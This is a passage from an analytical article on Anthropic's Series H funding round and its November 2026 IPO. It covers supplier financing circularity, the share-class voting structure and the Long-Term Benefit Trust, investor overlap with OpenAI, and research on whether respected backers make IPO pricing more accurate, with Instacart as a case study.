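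The seven buyers' purchases are poor evidence that $83 was a fair price, because they had agreed in advance to pay whatever the IPO price turned out to be. A fund in the public offering could have dropped out if it thought $83 was too much. When Anthropic named the seven on 10 November, it expected to sell at $70 to $78. The price rose above that range and their total stayed at $26 billion, so they got about 20 million fewer shares than they would have at $78.

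Part of the money also came from earlier commitments. Google paid about $10 billion, and the financing that Anthropic could still request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD had earlier agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner found that AMD's $2.5 billion purchase in November counted toward that commitment. Together, the Google and AMD purchases made up $12.5 billion of the $26 billion, or 48%.

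Anthropic benefited from getting the $12.5 billion early because it no longer had to meet revenue targets or wait for chips to arrive. But adding the full $26 billion to the financing Google and AMD had already promised would count that $12.5 billion twice.

The other $13.5 billion came from the remaining five companies, including about $1 billion from Broadcom. Some of this may also have been promised earlier. Microsoft and Nvidia had committed up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in November 2025, and Series G included only a portion of that. The seven companies' investment was therefore a stronger sign that Anthropic's suppliers wanted it to have plenty of cash than that they had just decided its shares were cheap.

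### Whether the financing is circular

AllMind lists "investor-supplier circularity" among the risks of the IPO. The worry is that a supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and both companies appear to be growing, even without outside demand. The supplier reports more sales and a larger backlog of orders. The customer can offer more of its own product and raise its next round at a higher price, which increases the value of the supplier's stake.

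Something similar happened in the late 1990s, when telecoms equipment makers, including Lucent, lent young phone companies money to buy their equipment. The sales looked real until the phone companies failed, and the equipment makers lost both the customers and the loans.

Anthropic is an important customer for its suppliers. Sean calculates that its minimum spending with Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that AWS had under contract at the end of September. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, so some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its investors.

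The strongest evidence against the circular account is that customers' payments now cover Anthropic's computing costs. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. Even if all of that revenue had gone to computing, investors or lenders would have had to pay for about half of it. A year later, these costs had fallen to 55% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, which left $7.1 billion before wages and other costs. The criticism therefore describes Anthropic in early 2025 much better than the company that sold Series H shares.

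Customers also needed the capacity. Demand for Claude had strained Anthropic's systems at peak hours before the round, which is hard to explain if its suppliers were creating the demand by paying for machines that nobody used. Firms such as Capital Group and GIC also paid the Series H price, and they had no known contract to sell Anthropic computing through which they could recover their money.

These replies don't settle the matter for the years ahead. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue rose 47%. At the end of September, it had committed to pay $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was slightly less, at about $67.8 billion. Unless revenue kept growing, Anthropic would again need investors' money to pay part of the bill.

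Anthropic could afford this for a while. It had about $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales. It also has some freedom to cut back, because its agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI division becomes cancellable in early 2027, in two stages, with 90 days' notice.

The evidence from the independent buyers is also limited. They did not benefit from Anthropic's cloud bills, but the growth they were paying for depended partly on capacity that Amazon, Google and Broadcom had helped to finance. If those suppliers had offered less generous terms, Anthropic would have had to pay more of its bills in cash or grow more slowly, and a careful fund should have allowed for that risk in the price it paid.

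Amazon and Google would also suffer more than a fund if demand for Claude fell short. A fund could lose what it paid for its shares, but the cloud companies could lose that and be left with data centres built for a customer that could no longer pay. Other AI companies might take over some of the capacity. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips from 2027, as Amazon announced with its first-quarter results.

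## Voting rights, information rights and stakes in OpenAI

Along with their economic stake, the Series H investors received priority in a sale and a part in choosing one director. Large private investors usually also see confidential accounts. Most such rights end at an IPO. Since November, Anthropic's outside shareholders have been unable to outvote its seven founders, even if they all vote together.

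### What the preferred stock carried

Series H holders could convert their shares into common stock, or take back the purchase price if Anthropic was sold. These rights protected their money but gave them no influence over how Anthropic was run; any influence had to come through the board.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board shortly before the IPO. Common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elected four. Holders of voting preferred stock elected the remaining one, Yasmin Razavi.

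Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm that led an Anthropic round in 2023 and is not on the Series H list. The Series H buyers could not have replaced Razavi by themselves, because their $50 billion of new money bought about 85 million shares, while Series F and Series G had created about 208 million between them.

Razavi, the preferred shareholders' director, had some leverage over new share issues, though not a veto. A simple majority of the board could issue stock, but for certain kinds, such as a new employee option plan, anti-dilution terms applied if Razavi had not approved. Terms like these usually let preferred shares convert into more common shares, so the other holders bear more of the dilution.

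An earlier version of the charter came closer to giving investors a veto. It required either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board to approve any decision on a list that Anthropic kept confidential. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the Trust's four could not have met the threshold alone. The clause was no longer in the charter by October 2026, though loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave Razavi some powers.

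Anthropic later filed that agreement with the S-1, as Rijo reported. American startups often adapt such agreements from a template by the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body. The template, *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), covers the registration of shares for resale and promises by the company. Under such agreements, larger investors typically receive quarterly accounts and the annual budget, and can inspect the books and buy a proportionate part of each new round.

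Those promises normally end when a company lists. It must then publish its accounts, and the SEC's Regulation FD restricts it from giving important information to favoured investors first. Altimeter, which saw Anthropic's internal forecasts in May, should now have to wait for the quarterly report.

Registration rights usually survive the IPO, but they are of little use to most of the Series H buyers. Investors can't freely resell privately bought shares to the public until the company registers them with the SEC or an exemption applies. The usual exemption applies once an ordinary holder has owned the shares for six months and the company has been filing public reports for 90 days. Both conditions will be met by mid-February 2027, so only a lock-up lasting past then would keep these investors from selling. A holder with enough influence to count as an affiliate can sell only a limited amount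 each quarter under the exemption, so it would have more use for registration.

The buyers may also have negotiated a guaranteed minimum return at the IPO. If they did, the guarantee probably cost Anthropic nothing, because the IPO price was about 40% above what the buyers had paid.

### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic now has five classes of shares, all of them common stock. The S-1 sets out their rights:

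| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, financial investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
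| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, so preferred shareholders no longer have a seat of their own. The founders can fill all three seats. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, named the Amodeis for two of them, with the third still open in September.

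Issuing new shares can't dilute the Class F vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% and still keep their voting power. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The Trust would still elect a majority of the board after that.

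The Class F share did not exist when the Series H investors bought their shares. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' control some months later, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Two people familiar with the matter had told the same publication for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic went ahead, so enough shareholders must have agreed.

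The investors had little reason to fight over votes. Doing so might have delayed an IPO that was about to make them a great deal of money, and technology investors have often done well without control. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that weak shareholders improve a company, because founders can usually demand extra votes only when investors are already desperate to buy.

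The Trust's board majority is recent and unsettled. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates it to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three Trust directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

Trustees choose new members and serve renewable one-year terms. As of October, they were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that the fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. None of the four represents an investor, but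 a trustee who might later want a job at the company is not fully independent of its management.

### What a 1% holding can decide

GIC reportedly owned about 1% of Anthropic after the IPO, a stake worth some $15 billion at the IPO price. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund together hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, so Class A can make up no more than about two-thirds. If GIC's stake is all Class A, it is about 1.5% of that class. Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, so GIC would have roughly 0.75%.

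That is not enough to decide a vote, because GIC would lose by 49.9% to 50.1% even with every other Class A share on its side. In practice, it would lose by more, because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. These shares make up around 14% of the class and raise the founders' total to about 57% of the vote. Rijo found that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities can't revoke. Anthropic stated on the cover of the S-1 that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a majority of independent directors.

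Class A votes could matter if the founders disagreed. If no majority of founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A holders in effect decide. With seven founders, one abstention could cause a deadlock. A fund with 1% of the company would then have about 1.5% of the vote, though the founders' own shares would still be the largest known block.

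A 1% holder has more standing in court. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If the corporation is listed, shareholders who own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue to enforce that duty. GIC's stake is worth thousands of times the $2 million threshold. But judges defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and a shareholder could sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting safety as easily as for neglecting profit.

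The S-1 showed no hedge fund or venture firm with 5% or more of Anthropic. This is weak evidence about how much they believed in the company, since a 5% stake would have cost about $48 billion at the Series H price, nearly all the new money in the round. Lightspeed's $25 billion holding, among the largest known, is about 1.7%. Without a 5% stake, a dissatisfied investor would need many allies just to make a protest vote look serious.

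### Whether investors can weaken the safety commitments

According to the Reuters story, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its governance structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even in the long term, and lower the value of Class A shares. Anthropic gave the example of image and video generators, which it had chosen not to build so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. The example is mild, because a company short of computing capacity might have skipped those products anyway. But an investor who disliked the choice would not be able to vote to reverse it.

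Before the IPO, it was less clear that investors were powerless. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. It said Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

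Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School saw the same power as a strength. In their view, a guardian whom nobody can remove may damage both the investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, could not easily remove its independent directors. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, then overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

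Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that Anthropic's trustees would avoid such a fight because investors could remove them. Fried expected the trustees to give up any plan that investors strongly disliked. If Fried was right, the Series H investors had influence over safety decisions in May without having to vote.

The S-1 seems to have changed who can make that threat. Mowshowitz read it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees' Class E shares vote only on limited matters. On that reading, outside investors have lost their best means of intimidating the trustees, but the trustees have a new reason for caution, because the people they might need to restrain can now overrule them. Many employees also own ordinary shares, so they may care about the share price.

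Investors can also apply pressure without votes, by refusing to put in more money. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. After the November sales, Anthropic had around $250 billion in cash and short-term investments. Revenue will have to cover most of the rest, and if it falls short, Anthropic will need to sell shares or borrow. A long safety delay would both reduce revenue and make investors harder to persuade. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 already played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

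OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 supports the idea that formal control is not enough. Its nonprofit board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and the board took Altman back. Microsoft had no seat on that board, but the money, computing capacity and jobs it could offer counted for more than formal control.

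Anthropic was in a far stronger position in May 2026, when it could easily have replaced any fund that threatened not to invest in the next round. Amazon and Google are harder to replace because Anthropic can't run Claude without their machines, but the filings don't show that either has used its contracts to press for a change in safety policy. The allocation of voting rights therefore protects Anthropic fairly well from any one shareholder, but much less if investors in general don't want to finance it.

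Shielding founders from investors also doesn't necessarily protect safety. According to the Reuters story, Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through extra votes, resisted shareholders' concerns about children's safety for years. In August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. In that case the shareholders were asking for more caution. Anthropic's structure protects whatever its founders decide, so how much it helps safety depends on their judgement and on the Trust's willingness to oppose them.

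### The investors that also own OpenAI

At least eleven of the firms Anthropic named in Series H have also owned stakes in OpenAI. Press accounts of OpenAI's fundraising in 2024 and 2025 list three of the four leads (Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia) and two of the co-leads (Coatue and D1). They also list Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, MGX and Blackstone. Lightspeed had an OpenAI stake it was planning to sell, and Amazon has invested in both companies.

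Dragoneer reportedly put $2.8 billion into OpenAI in August 2025, and it put more than $2 billion into Anthropic nine months later. The sums are similar enough that it is hard to infer a preference for either company.

A fund that is sure either Anthropic or OpenAI will dominate AI, but has no idea which, could put $1 billion into each. If the winner's shares quadruple and the loser's become worthless, the fund's $2 billion becomes $4 billion. The fund could therefore buy Anthropic shares while thinking it had an even chance of losing all the money it put into them, so the purchase would not show that it favoured Anthropic over OpenAI.

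The purchase is still informative, because the fund could have kept its OpenAI shares and declined to invest in the rival at a $965 billion valuation. The fund may also have been better informed than other buyers. OpenAI raised money in March and Anthropic in May, so a fund that took part in both rounds could compare two sets of confidential forecasts. But the purchase can't easily show that $965 billion was the right price for Anthropic in particular, rather than a reasonable price for a large share of the AI industry.

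Greenoaks, GIC, XN and Capital Group do not appear in those accounts of OpenAI's rounds, so their purchases are somewhat better evidence about Anthropic itself. But Greenoaks had also invested in another AI company, leading a 2025 round for Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded.

### The custom against backing rivals

Venture firms traditionally avoided investing in companies that competed directly with each other. A partner on a startup's board learns its plans and is supposed to help it win, which creates a conflict of interest if the firm also owns part of a rival. Founders also talk to each other, so a firm with a reputation for divided loyalty may not be offered the next good deal.

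Sequoia once went further than almost any other investor to avoid backing competing companies. In 2020, soon after investing $21 million in Finix, a payments company, it decided that Finix competed with Stripe, which it had backed for years. It gave up its shares and board seat and let Finix keep the money. When Sequoia first bought Anthropic shares in 2026, it already owned stakes in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

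The custom makes less sense for a round like Series H. A lead that bought 0.2% of the company got no board seat and could do little to help Anthropic win. Crossover and mutual funds never followed the custom, because owning shares in competing companies is normal in the stock market. When two companies raise tens of billions of dollars within three months, there may not be enough large investors for each to have a separate group.

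In October 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic. Altman later gave a narrower account under oath: investors who received OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. Altimeter, Fidelity and MGX all took part in that round and later bought Anthropic shares, so any request for exclusivity did not keep them from investing in Anthropic for long.

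Contracts usually deal with the problem by restricting information. The NVCA template lets a company withhold information from competitors, but it normally doesn't count a financial firm as a competitor if the firm owns only a minority of a rival and has no right to a seat on the rival's board. Investors must still keep what they learn confidential. A large firm can also assign separate teams to the two companies, though both teams may report to the same founder, who decides how much to invest in each. A contract can't prevent a founder who has seen OpenAI's forecasts from being influenced by them when reading Anthropic's.

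Competition law is a smaller obstacle for the funds. The US Clayton Act generally bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and officials have applied this to investment firms that send different people to each board. The Series H leads did not get board seats with their shares. The act also covers share purchases that may substantially reduce competition, but it exempts purely passive investments. Some economists argue that companies compete less when the same funds own shares in them. Their research is mostly about airlines and banks, where the funds held much larger stakes, and other economists dispute the results.

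Officials have paid more attention to the cloud companies. Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported. In November 2024, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its Anthropic stake as part of the case over Google's dominance in search. It dropped the proposal in March 2025, after Anthropic argued that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete. Google's shares carry almost no votes, which makes it harder to argue that Google controls a rival, but its influence has always come less from votes than from supplying chips that Anthropic runs on.

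## What research on earlier listings says about such backing

The Series H investors had too few votes to change much at Anthropic, so they mattered to later buyers mainly for what their purchases might reveal about the company. Research on earlier listings provides good evidence that companies with such investors are more likely to go public, mixed evidence that their IPOs are priced more accurately, and almost no evidence that their shares do better afterwards.

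### Why an informed purchase might reassure later buyers

A company selling shares knows more about itself than the buyers do, and it can charge more if it hides bad news. If its shares are equally likely to be worth $100 or $60, and only the company knows which, buyers have no reason to pay more than $80. A company whose shares are worth $100 may refuse to sell at that price, so buyers should suspect that shares offered at $80 are really worth $60. It doesn't help for the company to say its shares are worth $100, because a company with $60 shares could say the same.

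An investor who has examined the accounts and still pays close to $100 can solve this problem only if later buyers have a reason to trust that investor. Megginson and Weiss (1991), in *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings*, set three conditions for such backing to be believable. The investor must have a reputation to lose, and that reputation must be worth more than anything the investor could gain by misleading buyers once. The backing must also be expensive for the company, especially when outsiders know little about it, so that weak companies can't buy a good name. Backing is more credible if the investor keeps its shares after the IPO, because an investor who sells nothing can't profit directly from an inflated IPO price.

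The Series H leads easily meet the condition about reputation. Sequoia already had nine listings in under five years in Megginson and Weiss's 1980s sample, and held a board seat at about two-thirds of those companies. The gain from misleading buyers is harder to judge, because these funds own far larger stakes than any venture firm did then. But a lock-up makes misleading them risky, since the company has to publish results before the fund can sell.

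Series H fits the condition about cost worst. In the 1980s, venture capitalists expected returns of 25% to more than 50% a year, and could often replace the founder if the company missed its targets. Founders have since gained bargaining power. Ewens and Farre-Mensa, in *Private or Public Equity*, found that founders raising their first round of venture capital now keep 30% more of the equity than they did two decades ago, and are more likely to control the board. Anthropic was turning investors away and gave the lead investors no board seats. A weak company could hardly have attracted so much demand, but the terms of the backing are little evidence of Anthropic's quality.

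### The original evidence from venture capital

Researchers usually test certification by measuring underpricing, which is how far the shares close above the IPO price on the first day of trading. If a company sells shares at $10 and they close at $12, it could probably have charged more. Buyers who trust the backers should need less of a discount.

Megginson and Weiss paired 320 venture-backed companies that listed between January 1983 and September 1987 with 320 companies without venture backing in the same industries, matching the size of the offerings as closely as they could. The venture-backed shares rose an average of 7.1% on the first day, and the others 11.9%. Banks also charged the venture-backed companies less, 7.4% of the offer price against 8.2%. The venture capitalists mostly kept their shares. They owned 36.6% of the average company before the IPO and 26.3% afterwards, and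 in more than half of the IPOs they sold nothing.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. When Megginson and Weiss used 991 companies without venture backing from all industries, the gap almost disappeared, at 7.1% against 7.6%. They reasonably explained that about half of those companies were in industries where venture capitalists didn't invest at all. But both comparisons are sensible, so the result still needs support from other evidence.

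Later studies disagree. *Venture Capitalist Certification of IPOs* (2005) examined 4,606 IPOs from 1986 to 2000 and linked venture backing, particularly by better firms, to lower costs and shorter lock-ups. In *IPO underpricing, wealth losses and the curious role of venture capitalists*, Ljungqvist argued that underpricing can be a misleading measure because owners differ in how much they care about it. If an IPO is 15% too cheap, owners who sell half of their company lose about 7% of its value. Owners who sell only 5% lose less than 1%, so they have much less reason to push for a better price. Ljungqvist measured the owners' losses instead, using data from the 1980s and 1990s, and found that venture backing made no difference.

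The companies in these studies were also very different from Anthropic. The average venture-backed offering in Megginson and Weiss's sample raised $19.7 million, and Anthropic raised more than 4,000 times as much. Investors buying shares in a small, obscure company may depend on the reputation of its backers, but Anthropic's buyers had a long S-1 and months of press coverage to read.

### The selection problem

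Venture capitalists and large funds choose their companies carefully, and those companies might have done just as well without them. If a fund invests only in companies that have already hired banks for an IPO, most of them will list soon. Someone who looked only at the results might conclude that the fund's money caused the IPOs.

If funds are good at spotting companies that are about to list, their presence helps predict an IPO even if it changes nothing. But this selection is a serious problem for the certification theory, in which the investor's name itself makes buyers willing to pay more. Megginson and Weiss matched companies by industry and size, but admitted that they couldn't tell whether the companies without venture backing had sought it and been refused. The venture-backed IPOs may have been better priced simply because the companies were better.

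### Whether such backing means an IPO is near

Kwon, Lowry and Qian (2018), in *Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms*, collected the private holdings of 14 fund families, including Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, from 1995 to 2016. The families had invested in 270 of the 28,516 American venture-backed companies in the sample. Of those 270 companies, 31% went public, compared with 5% of the rest.

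Much of this gap comes from selection. Mutual funds mostly bought into companies that were already large and had well-connected venture backers, while the other group included thousands of startups that never got far. In a fairer test, Kwon and colleagues compared companies that were still private in 2016 but seemed developed enough to list, pairing them by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. Executives or venture backers had discussed IPO plans at half the companies with mutual fund money and at fewer than a tenth of the others.

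Yet the money itself seems to delay the IPO. A company with enough private capital can put off the demands of being listed, such as publishing its accounts and answering to public shareholders every quarter. To separate this effect from the funds' choice of companies, Kwon and colleagues looked for companies whose investors' connections gave them a better chance of getting mutual fund money, for reasons unrelated to the companies' own progress. For example, the venture firm Shasta Ventures had backed both Apptio and HubSpot. When T. Rowe Price invested in Apptio in 2012, Shasta gained a contact that could also help HubSpot. Kwon and colleagues estimated that, among companies that eventually listed or were acquired, mutual fund money kept them private for about 1.8 years longer.

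This method works only if the connections don't affect IPO timing in some other way. Well-connected venture firms may also be better firms, and better firms tend to get their companies to an IPO or a sale sooner, which would probably make the estimated delay too small.

The findings are consistent if mutual funds pick companies that intend to list and then give them enough money to wait. Mutual fund investment makes an IPO more likely, but not imminent. Only 43% of the companies with mutual fund money that had first raised venture capital between 2001 and 2010 had listed, even though they had had years to do so.

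Mutual funds also often invest in late rounds, so their presence in one is not very distinctive. *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists* (Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng, 2018) covers 742 rounds at 156 highly valued startups between 2010 and 2016. Mutual funds joined none of the seed rounds, the earliest kind, but took part in almost half of those at Series H or later. Capital Group and Fidelity's participation in May 2026 was therefore fairly ordinary, apart from the sums involved.

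### Whether the IPO price is more accurate

*Public Market Players in the Private World* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2021) found that IPOs were less underpriced when investors that mainly buy listed shares had invested beforehand. The study is especially relevant to Series H because it covers hedge funds as well as mutual funds. An earlier version, in Wang's *Three Essays on Financial Economics* (2019), gives the details. Of 1,898 venture-backed companies that listed between 1980 and 2015, 202 had at least one such investor. Shares in those companies rose about 3.4 percentage points less on the first day, in a sample where the average rise was around 25%.

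To deal with selection, Wang first compared each of these companies with five others that had looked about equally likely to attract such an investor, judging by their age, funding history and other characteristics. The difference in underpricing remained. The comparison can't rule out that it was caused by something the data don't record, such as the quality of the management.

The second step used a scandal from 2003, when American authorities accused several mutual fund families of letting favoured clients trade at other savers' expense. Savers withdrew their money, which made the families less likely to invest in startups for reasons unrelated to the startups themselves. Companies that lost potential investors in this way had larger first-day share price rises. This is better evidence that the investors made a difference, although it covers only mutual funds and an unusual few years.

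However, the likely reason is that these companies could bargain harder with banks, which has little to do with certification. Wang did not find that the effect was larger when the investors had better records, or that banks revised the IPO price less between the first filing and the sale, as would be expected if the investors' judgement reassured buyers. The pattern fitted the bargaining explanation instead. Venture-backed companies often accept a lower IPO price to hire a bank whose star analysts can interest large investors in the shares. A company that already has large investors needs those analysts less, so it can bargain harder. Anthropic already had plenty of attention, so it probably gained little from this.

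Kwon and colleagues found no evidence that mutual fund money reduced underpricing. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Kwon and colleagues studied only mutual funds, from 14 families. But they suggest that any effect is modest and depends on which investors a study counts. Wang also excluded companies with two classes of common stock, which usually carry unequal votes, so the sample offers little evidence about companies whose founders hold special voting shares, as Anthropic's do.

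Large investors may push the IPO price down. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the “Big Three” Help Cause IPO Underpricing* (2025) describes research on BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity, whose orders banks badly want. Banks ask these buyers what they would pay, and the answers influence the final price, so the buyers have good reason to answer low. In IPOs from 2002 to 2022, underpricing averaged 16.7 percentage points higher when all three took part. Between 2012 and 2019, among companies that sounded out large investors early, the difference was about 8 points, though this estimate is imprecise.

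The researchers argue that selection doesn't explain their result, because the shares showed no unusual returns later. That argument seems incomplete, because an IPO in high demand will attract all three managers and jump on the first day even if none of them affects the price. Still, the research points to a conflict of interest that certification doesn't account for. Fidelity already owned Anthropic shares, which gave it a reason to want a high price, but any fund hoping to buy many more in the IPO would have wanted a low one.

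Early investors seem to get more shares in the IPO. Kwon and colleagues found that fund families that had invested beforehand received shares in 64% of cases, compared with 21% in similar IPOs where they hadn't. The 64% figure is based on only 14 cases, all from three fund families with ties to investment banks.

Contract terms can also weaken the signal from a purchase. Chernenko and colleagues read the legal documents that set out investors' rights in each round. After controlling for the year, the stage of the round and the company's valuation, they found that investors in rounds with mutual funds were 18 percentage points more likely to have the right to ask for their money back and 19 points more likely to have the right to block an IPO at a low valuation.

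Mutual funds may have bargained for the protections or picked rounds that already offered them, and Chernenko and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which from their data. Either way, an outsider can learn less from the headline price about what the fund thinks an ordinary share is worth. The pattern doesn't come only from differences between companies, because the researchers also compared rounds at the same company.

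Informed investors also disagree. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* covers 230 private securities held by 204 funds from 2010 to 2016. It found that valuations differed by 10% on average when several fund families owned the same security, and that 42% of prices stayed the same from one quarter to the next. Kwon and colleagues found less disagreement, with a median difference of zero but a few very large gaps. Many funds copy the price of the latest round, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

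Mutual funds may at least be hard to fool. According to Alpha Architect's *Mutual fund investments in private firms*, the published version of the Kwon study also tested whether venture capitalists use mutual funds as "dumb money" that will overpay, and found little sign that rounds with mutual funds were overpriced. Everybody in a round usually pays the same price, so venture capitalists who invest alongside the funds would also overpay if the round were overpriced.

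### Whether the shares do well afterwards

Wang found no significant link between early backing by these investors and a company's long-term returns after its IPO. This is to be expected if the market works reasonably well. The backers' names are public before the IPO, so the price should already reflect whatever investors can learn from them.

Early investors' returns can give a misleadingly good impression. Kwon and colleagues calculated a median gain of 126% from the fund's purchase to the end of the first day of trading. That figure covers only investments that ended in an IPO, and anyone who bought at the end of that first day got none of the gain.

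There is less research on hedge funds, and most of it concerns what the funds gain. Wang cites work by Aragon and Lindsey, who found that a hedge fund's experience with startups predicted better returns on the listed shares it held. That suggests these funds are skilled at judging companies, but it doesn't show that other people can profit by copying their purchases after reading about them.

Studies of sovereign funds mostly cover companies that are already listed. Share prices tend to rise when a sovereign fund buys, but by less than when a comparable private investor does. A purchase by GIC or MGX is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's shares will do well, and it is unclear how far these findings apply to a private round.

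Euromoney's *Why private capital will dominate markets for the decades to come* cites a PitchBook count of ten American technology companies that were worth at least $1 billion when they listed between 2009 and 2014. Only four were worth more in May 2018 than at their debut. Ten companies are too few to prove much, and the count doesn't separate them by backer. But American share prices rose a great deal over those years, so this is a poor record for companies that had all persuaded sophisticated investors to pay high prices.

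### Instacart

In March 2021, the grocery delivery company Instacart raised $265 million at a $39 billion valuation from existing investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, D1, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. All of these except Andreessen Horowitz later appeared on Anthropic's Series H list. When Instacart listed in September 2023, it was worth about a quarter of its 2021 valuation.

| | March 2021 round | September 2023 IPO |
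|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $125 | $30 |
| Valuation | $39 billion | About $10 billion |
| Revenue in the previous calendar year | $1.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Valuation divided by that revenue | 26 | 4 |

Instacart's revenue still grew by about 73% between the two years in the table, and the company went from a loss to a profit. But investors in 2021 were paying for growth during the pandemic, when people afraid to go to shops ordered groceries online and interest rates were close to zero. By 2023, rates had risen sharply and the number of orders had almost stopped growing. If the Series H multiple had shrunk by the same proportion as Instacart's, it would have fallen from 20.5 to about 3.

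Nobody could have predicted this from the names in the 2021 round, since the investors themselves evidently didn't expect it. The names also didn't show how little was at stake. The round sold only about 0.7% of the company, and the investors Instacart named already owned shares. Sequoia had first invested in 2013, at a tiny fraction of the later price, and still had a large overall profit at the IPO. An investor in that position can buy a few expensive shares without risking much of what it has already made.

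Series H was a more serious test of the price, because the new money bought about 5% of Anthropic and some of it came from Capital Group, which had no known earlier stake. Anthropic also listed less than six months after the round, whereas Instacart took two and a half years, which left plenty of time for the market to turn. But nobody could be sure in May that the IPO would come so soon, and technology shares can fall a long way in six months.

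Instacart's shares closed their first day at $33.70, about 12% above the IPO price. A study of underpricing would therefore record a fairly ordinary IPO and omit the 76% loss for investors who had paid $125. Most research on certification has the same limit, because it tests whether respected backers make the IPO price more accurate. Readers of the Series H list wanted to know whether the private round's price was right.

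Sequoia and D1 were also among five investors that offered to buy up to a combined $400 million of shares in Instacart's IPO. Both were willing to invest in the company at $125 a share and again at $30.

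## How the round's investors fared in the November 2026 listing

Instacart's 2021 investors waited two and a half years for an IPO. The Series H investors had good reason to expect a shorter wait, because *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) had described the company's preparations almost six months before the round. But in May they couldn't know when the IPO would come, what the public would pay or how soon they could sell.

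### What commentators made of the round in May

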